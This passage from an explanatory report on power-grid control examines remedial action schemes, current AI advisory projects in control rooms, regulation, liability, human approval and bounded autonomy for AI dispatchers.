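Nobody checks these signals one at a time. NERC's *Real Power Balancing Control Performance* limits the results instead. When frequency is low, ACE may not stay below

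$$-10B\,\frac{(F_{\text{low}} - F_S)^2}{F_A - F_S}$$

for more than 30 consecutive minutes. On the eastern grid $F_{\text{low}}$ is 59.946 Hz, so at 59.98 Hz the limit for this area is −73 MW and an ACE of −70 MW is just acceptable. At 59.97 Hz the limit tightens to −49 MW. There is also a yearly score, in which errors that push frequency further from its schedule count against the area and errors that pull it back count in its favour.

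Automatic generation control can be judged by its results because it makes modest changes to generators that are already running, and operators can see a mistake in the measured frequency. This approach is less suitable for decisions whose errors stay hidden until a fault. Automatic generation control can also do harm while working as designed. In the western outage of August 1996, it put more power onto lines that were already stressed.

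### Remedial action schemes

A *remedial action scheme* detects a particular emergency and takes an action that engineers chose in advance. In the three-bus triangle with 250 MW lines, the N-1 rule limits the transfer from bus 1 to bus 3 to 250 MW. A scheme could raise that limit to 300 MW. The operator *arms* it whenever the transfer exceeds 250 MW. If relays then detect that any line has opened, the scheme disconnects 50 MW of generation at bus 1 and a 50 MW factory at bus 3 whose owner has agreed to be disconnected. This reduces the flow on the remaining route to 250 MW, all within a fraction of a second.

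The factory loses some production if the scheme acts unnecessarily. If the scheme fails to act when it should, 300 MW stays on a 250 MW route, so engineers usually install duplicate relays and communication links.

NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023) covers both kinds of failure. For all but schemes with limited impact, planners must show that an accidental operation caused by one faulty component would leave the grid stable, without overloads or a cascade. They must also show that one failed component would not stop the grid from meeting its performance requirements when the scheme is needed. The *reliability coordinator*, which oversees a wide area, has four months to review a new scheme, and the owner can't use it until the coordinator approves. Further checks follow:

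| Event | What must follow |
|---|---|
| Every five years | Planners evaluate the scheme again, including its interactions with other schemes |
| Every six years (twelve if its impact is limited) | The owner tests that it works |
| An operation, or a failure to operate | The owner helps analyse it within 120 days |
| Discovery of a deficiency | The owner helps write a corrective plan within six months |

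The blackout of 8 September 2011 shows why the review matters. A 500 kV line in Arizona tripped, and much of San Diego's supply shifted to the lines from the north. About eleven minutes later, a scheme protecting a smaller line disconnected generators just across the Mexican border, which pushed more power onto the northern route. When the current there passed 8,000 amps, another scheme cut San Diego off from the north. The city went dark, both reactors at the San Onofre nuclear plant shut down, and about 2.7 million customers across the region lost power.

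The equipment followed its settings during the separation, but the design was at fault because the two schemes together removed supply that San Diego needed. The joint inquiry by FERC and NERC found that the western region had defined such schemes more narrowly than NERC did, so some had not received the required review.

Binding rules for reviewing these schemes took years to establish. NERC adopted its first standard in 2005, but FERC considered it a "fill-in-the-blank" standard because it relied on regional review procedures that NERC had not submitted. FERC approved the present standard in September 2017.

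Regulators accept these schemes because each has a narrow job and fixed logic, and because reviewers can work out how it might fail. A learned controller fits this system badly. NERC's standard requires new approval for any change to a scheme's logic, except to correct an existing error. An owner who retrained a neural network every month would have to apply for a new review each month, and each review can take four months.

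Guaranteed-safe AI could avoid this problem. The regulator could approve the checker, the specification and the backup, which stay fixed, and let the developers retrain the neural network as often as they liked. The world model would still need a new review when the grid changed. The current standard also doesn't provide for approving a checker in place of the logic it checks.

### What AI does in control rooms now

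AI projects for control rooms mostly give advice, and the ones that act do so in simulators:

| Project | Role | Setting | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to Run a Power Network | Acts | Simulator | Best entries combined learning with rules and simulation |
| GridOptions | Advises | Live control room | In use |
| AINETUS | Advises | Simulator, with a move to real operation planned | Open-source software |
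| Genesis Mission grid projects | Advise operators and planners | Mostly simulation, with one utility trial planned | Too early |
| NESO solar forecasting | Advises | Live control room | Reported saving of £30 million a year |
| NESO Volta | Advises | Prototypes | Design ideas |

In *Learning to Run a Power Network*, a series of contests that began in 2019, software agents had to keep a simulated grid running, and a blackout ended the game. They did this mainly by changing how lines connect inside substations, which redirects power without paying any generator. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (de Mol, Viebahn and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the successful agents intervened only when the grid was in danger, and that many simulated an action before taking it. The runner-up in 2021 was an expert system built on engineers'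 rules.

De Mol and colleagues' agents control grids of 5 and 14 buses in five-minute steps, while an opponent disconnects lines at random. The agents do nothing until a line reaches 95% of its capacity. On the 14-bus grid, they could choose from 178 switching actions, which allow about 390 billion arrangements. The researchers removed every action that could let a single outage automatically black out the grid, leaving 73 actions and about 330,000 arrangements. This is a simple form of safety by design, but it is weaker than the N-1 rule because it doesn't guarantee that the remaining lines stay within their limits after an outage.

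*AI4REALNET*, a European project with a budget of about €4 million, has built on this work. It runs until March 2027, and its partners include the French grid operator RTE and the Dutch-German operator TenneT. Its electricity assistant, AINETUS, suggests ways to relieve overloaded lines. LF Energy's *AINETUS* describes the assistant as extending operators' judgement rather than replacing it, and says voltage control is planned for later. One component tries to predict when the AI agent will fail. Bessa's *AINETUS*, a set of slides for LF Energy, gives April 2026 as the planned date for combining the components on a virtual machine at RTE. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* describes a second stage that would move the assistant from simulation to real operation and alert the operator when poor data prevents full autonomy.

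GridOptions has gone further. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, by Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, calls it the first AI decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. The tool presents evidence for and against several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject.

The US Department of Energy (DOE) runs the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. DOE's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists 278 awards across all fields, subject to negotiation. DOE wants AI to make grid decisions up to 20 to 100 times faster. The project closest to live operation is GRID-OPS-AI, which Oklahoma State University describes as "decision support, not autopilot". The researchers plan to test it on a platform that an Oklahoma electricity cooperative already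 uses and compare its cost, speed and reliability with current practice.

The largest of the grid projects is mainly for planning. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* gives a target of simulating a billion scenarios in 24 hours. At that rate, simulating all 166 million triple failures of a 1,000-component grid would take about four hours, instead of the 19 days calculated earlier for conventional software. A neural network's predictions are estimates, so they could help an operator decide which failures to study but could not prove that the others are harmless.

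NESO's AI work has produced the clearest financial result. *How can the energy sector leverage AI to deliver consumer benefits?*, by the technology trade body techUK, estimates that AI solar forecasting cuts balancing costs by about £30 million a year. NESO also commissioned the Smith Institute to build a model that recommends how much reserve to hold. According to the developer's own account, *National Energy System Operator*, engineers can adjust the level of risk and see what contributes to each recommendation.

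Under its Volta programme, NESO is working with Tapestry, a project at Alphabet's innovation lab, on AI for dispatch. NESO's *AI First design discovery and prototyping* describes Volta's purpose as "augmenting control room operations and decision support". The UK government's *Interim AI adoption plan clean energy* goes further and suggests training models on real grid operations to create the "world's most experienced control room operator". Those models would be trained on few severe emergencies, because operators' records contain few.

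### Who may decide

North American rules are written on the assumption that a person is in charge. NERC's glossary defines a system operator as an individual at a control centre, and an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel. Anyone responsible for reliability in a real-time post must pass NERC's examination and keep the certificate current. Generators and transmission companies must obey a reliability coordinator's instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would breach safety, equipment or legal requirements. In 2016 NERC adopted a standard that requires training on protection systems and remedial action schemes, so that operators know what the automatic equipment is likely to do.

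These definitions leave room for automatic generation control and remedial action schemes, which work under settings that people have approved. An AI system that issued its own instructions to power stations would be harder to fit within the definitions, because it couldn't hold a certificate and a company might reasonably question whether its instructions were binding.

In the European Union, each transmission operator is responsible for security in its own area and trains and certifies its own control room staff. In Britain, NESO's licence requires it to run the system efficiently and economically, and it must follow the security standard. These duties apply whether a person or a program chooses the dispatch plan, so delegating the choice to a program would not transfer the responsibility.

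The EU AI Act adds duties for AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity, which it classes as high-risk. It is unclear whether an AI dispatcher is a safety component. The Act's definition covers components whose failure endangers people or property, which suggests that it is. But the preamble describes safety components of critical infrastructure as ones that protect the infrastructure without being necessary for it to function. A runtime monitor fits that description better than a dispatcher does, so the Act could regulate the monitor more strictly than the dispatcher.

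The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep logs and design for human oversight, including a way to override or stop the system. Developers of high-risk electricity systems can assess their own compliance without an outside body. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Leyli-abadi and colleagues think the Act still needs more specialised rules for critical systems.

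### Evidence a regulator could accept

A formal proof would be only part of an application. The regulator would first need to know which decisions the controller could make and who had approved the specification. It could then rerun the checker on the operator's plans or pay an independent laboratory to do so. The operator would also have to supply its records comparing the model with real disturbances, and show that the monitor and backup work when meters, communications or the main controller fail.

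*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who believes most utilities could not yet trace an AI system's inputs and actions or explain why it acted as it did. A guaranteed-safe controller has an advantage because each certificate refers to a particular plan, model and set of measurements. If the operator stores the certificate with all three, an investigator can recheck it years later.

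Running the controller in *shadow mode*, where it makes decisions but nobody carries them out, would provide further evidence. Over ten weeks, the length of NESO's planned trial of lower inertia, a controller would make 20,160 five-minute decisions. Even if all of them were sound and independent, an operator could be 95% confident only that the error rate was below about one in 6,700. A 99% guarantee for a year would need an error rate of one in ten million. A trial would be more useful for measuring how often the checker rejects a plan or runs out of time, and how much the backup costs.

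Shadow mode also can't show how the market reacts, since owners respond only to instructions they receive. The next step would be a small live trial in which the system has authority over a few batteries.

North American companies already report misoperations of protection equipment to NERC every quarter, and ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) examines the three main categories of cause in its region. A similar register of rejected plans, switches to backup and wrong predictions would let operators learn from each other's failures.

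### Liability when the model was wrong

Suppose a controller proves that the grid can survive the loss of its largest generator. A fault then disconnects both that generator and a solar farm whose owner had certified that it would stay connected, and customers lose power even though the proof is valid.

The 2019 power cut is a partial precedent. The companies responsible for Hornsea 1 and Little Barford each voluntarily paid £4.5 million after their plants failed to stay connected. Ofgem did not find that the operator had failed to meet its requirements. By that reasoning, the solar farm's owner would be held responsible first for the blackout.

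The operator would be in a weaker position if it knew that such plants often tripped, or if it had ignored warnings from its own monitor. A proof could even count against the operator, because it states its assumptions in writing, and a lawyer could ask when anybody last tested them. A developer could be at fault if the software left out an equation that the contract required.

Sometimes nobody is at fault, because no reasonable test would have revealed the problem. Customers then bear most of the loss, as they usually do in a blackout. In the United States, many utilities' terms of service limit their liability for outages to gross negligence. The EU's new product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. They could help a householder whose property is damaged, but not a factory that loses a day's production.

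A contract could settle much of this in advance by stating who is responsible for each assumption in the proof. For example, the solar farm's owner would be responsible for its protection settings and the grid operator for its demand range. Someone would also have to insure or pay for risks that can't be identified beforehand.

### When approval becomes a formality

Human approval provides less protection than it appears to when the approver has no time or reason to disagree. In June 2026, NESO's control room took a balancing action about every 13 seconds, too often for engineers to examine each one.

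Familiarity makes this worse. If one recommendation in 10,000 is unsafe, an engineer might approve thousands of good ones before seeing a bad one, and would then probably miss it. The engineer can also be required to explain rejecting good advice, but usually doesn't have to explain accepting bad advice. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* covers a New York audit that cites the risk of utilities' "growing dependency" on AI.

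Alarms that sound when the AI system has low confidence help in those cases, but not when the system is wrong with high confidence. GridOptions gives engineers more reason to think by showing them several options, but this takes time that they have the day before and may not have in an emergency.

A grid operator could measure how reliably engineers catch unsafe recommendations by deliberately inserting some and counting how many the engineers reject. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, using images of weapons. A separate system would have to block any test recommendation that an engineer approved. If engineers caught only a third of these recommendations, their approval would not be a strong safeguard.

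With a formal checker in place, it would make more sense for engineers to approve the assumptions behind the next few hours of plans than to approve every plan. The checker is better at finding a line overload in a plan, but engineers are better at noticing problems with those assumptions, such as a storm arriving early or a power station's staff sounding unsure on the telephone.

### How much to automate

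The argument for limiting AI to advice is that people can recognise situations the model doesn't cover, and the public can hold them to account. This limit also fits existing law. PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, takes this view. Its chief strategy officer writes in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026) that "the discretion of the operator is more important than ever". But advice can't help in a cascade that lasts seconds, and at 13 seconds per decision, the engineer may have too little time to exercise real discretion.

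*Bounded autonomy* would let an AI system act alone within limits that a separate device enforces. Suppose NESO allowed a controller to move a group of batteries by up to 500 MW in either direction. The worst sudden error, from full charging to full discharging or the reverse, would be 1,000 MW. If the grid already held enough response for a loss of 1,800 MW, frequency would stay within its acceptable range even if the AI system were entirely wrong. NERC applies the same reasoning to the accidental operation of a remedial action scheme, and it requires no proof about the neural network.

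The bound has to cover more than total power. The same 1,000 MW could overload a line or raise local voltages, and a power station might fail while the response was already in use. Several controllers from different companies could also make the same mistake at once. San Diego's blackout involved two schemes that each followed its own settings, so regulators would have to review the limits together.

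Supporters of full automation can point to human errors, such as an analyst forgetting to restart MISO's state estimator in 2003, and to a job that is becoming too complex for unaided people. A machine can also compare far more plans in five minutes than a person can. But people would still have to decide how much risk customers should bear, which batteries to turn down first and what to do when the model fails. Engineers who took over only in emergencies would face the hardest problems with the least recent practice. A grid operator that automated routine dispatch would therefore have to keep its staff practising on simulators, and probably have them run the live grid at regular intervals.
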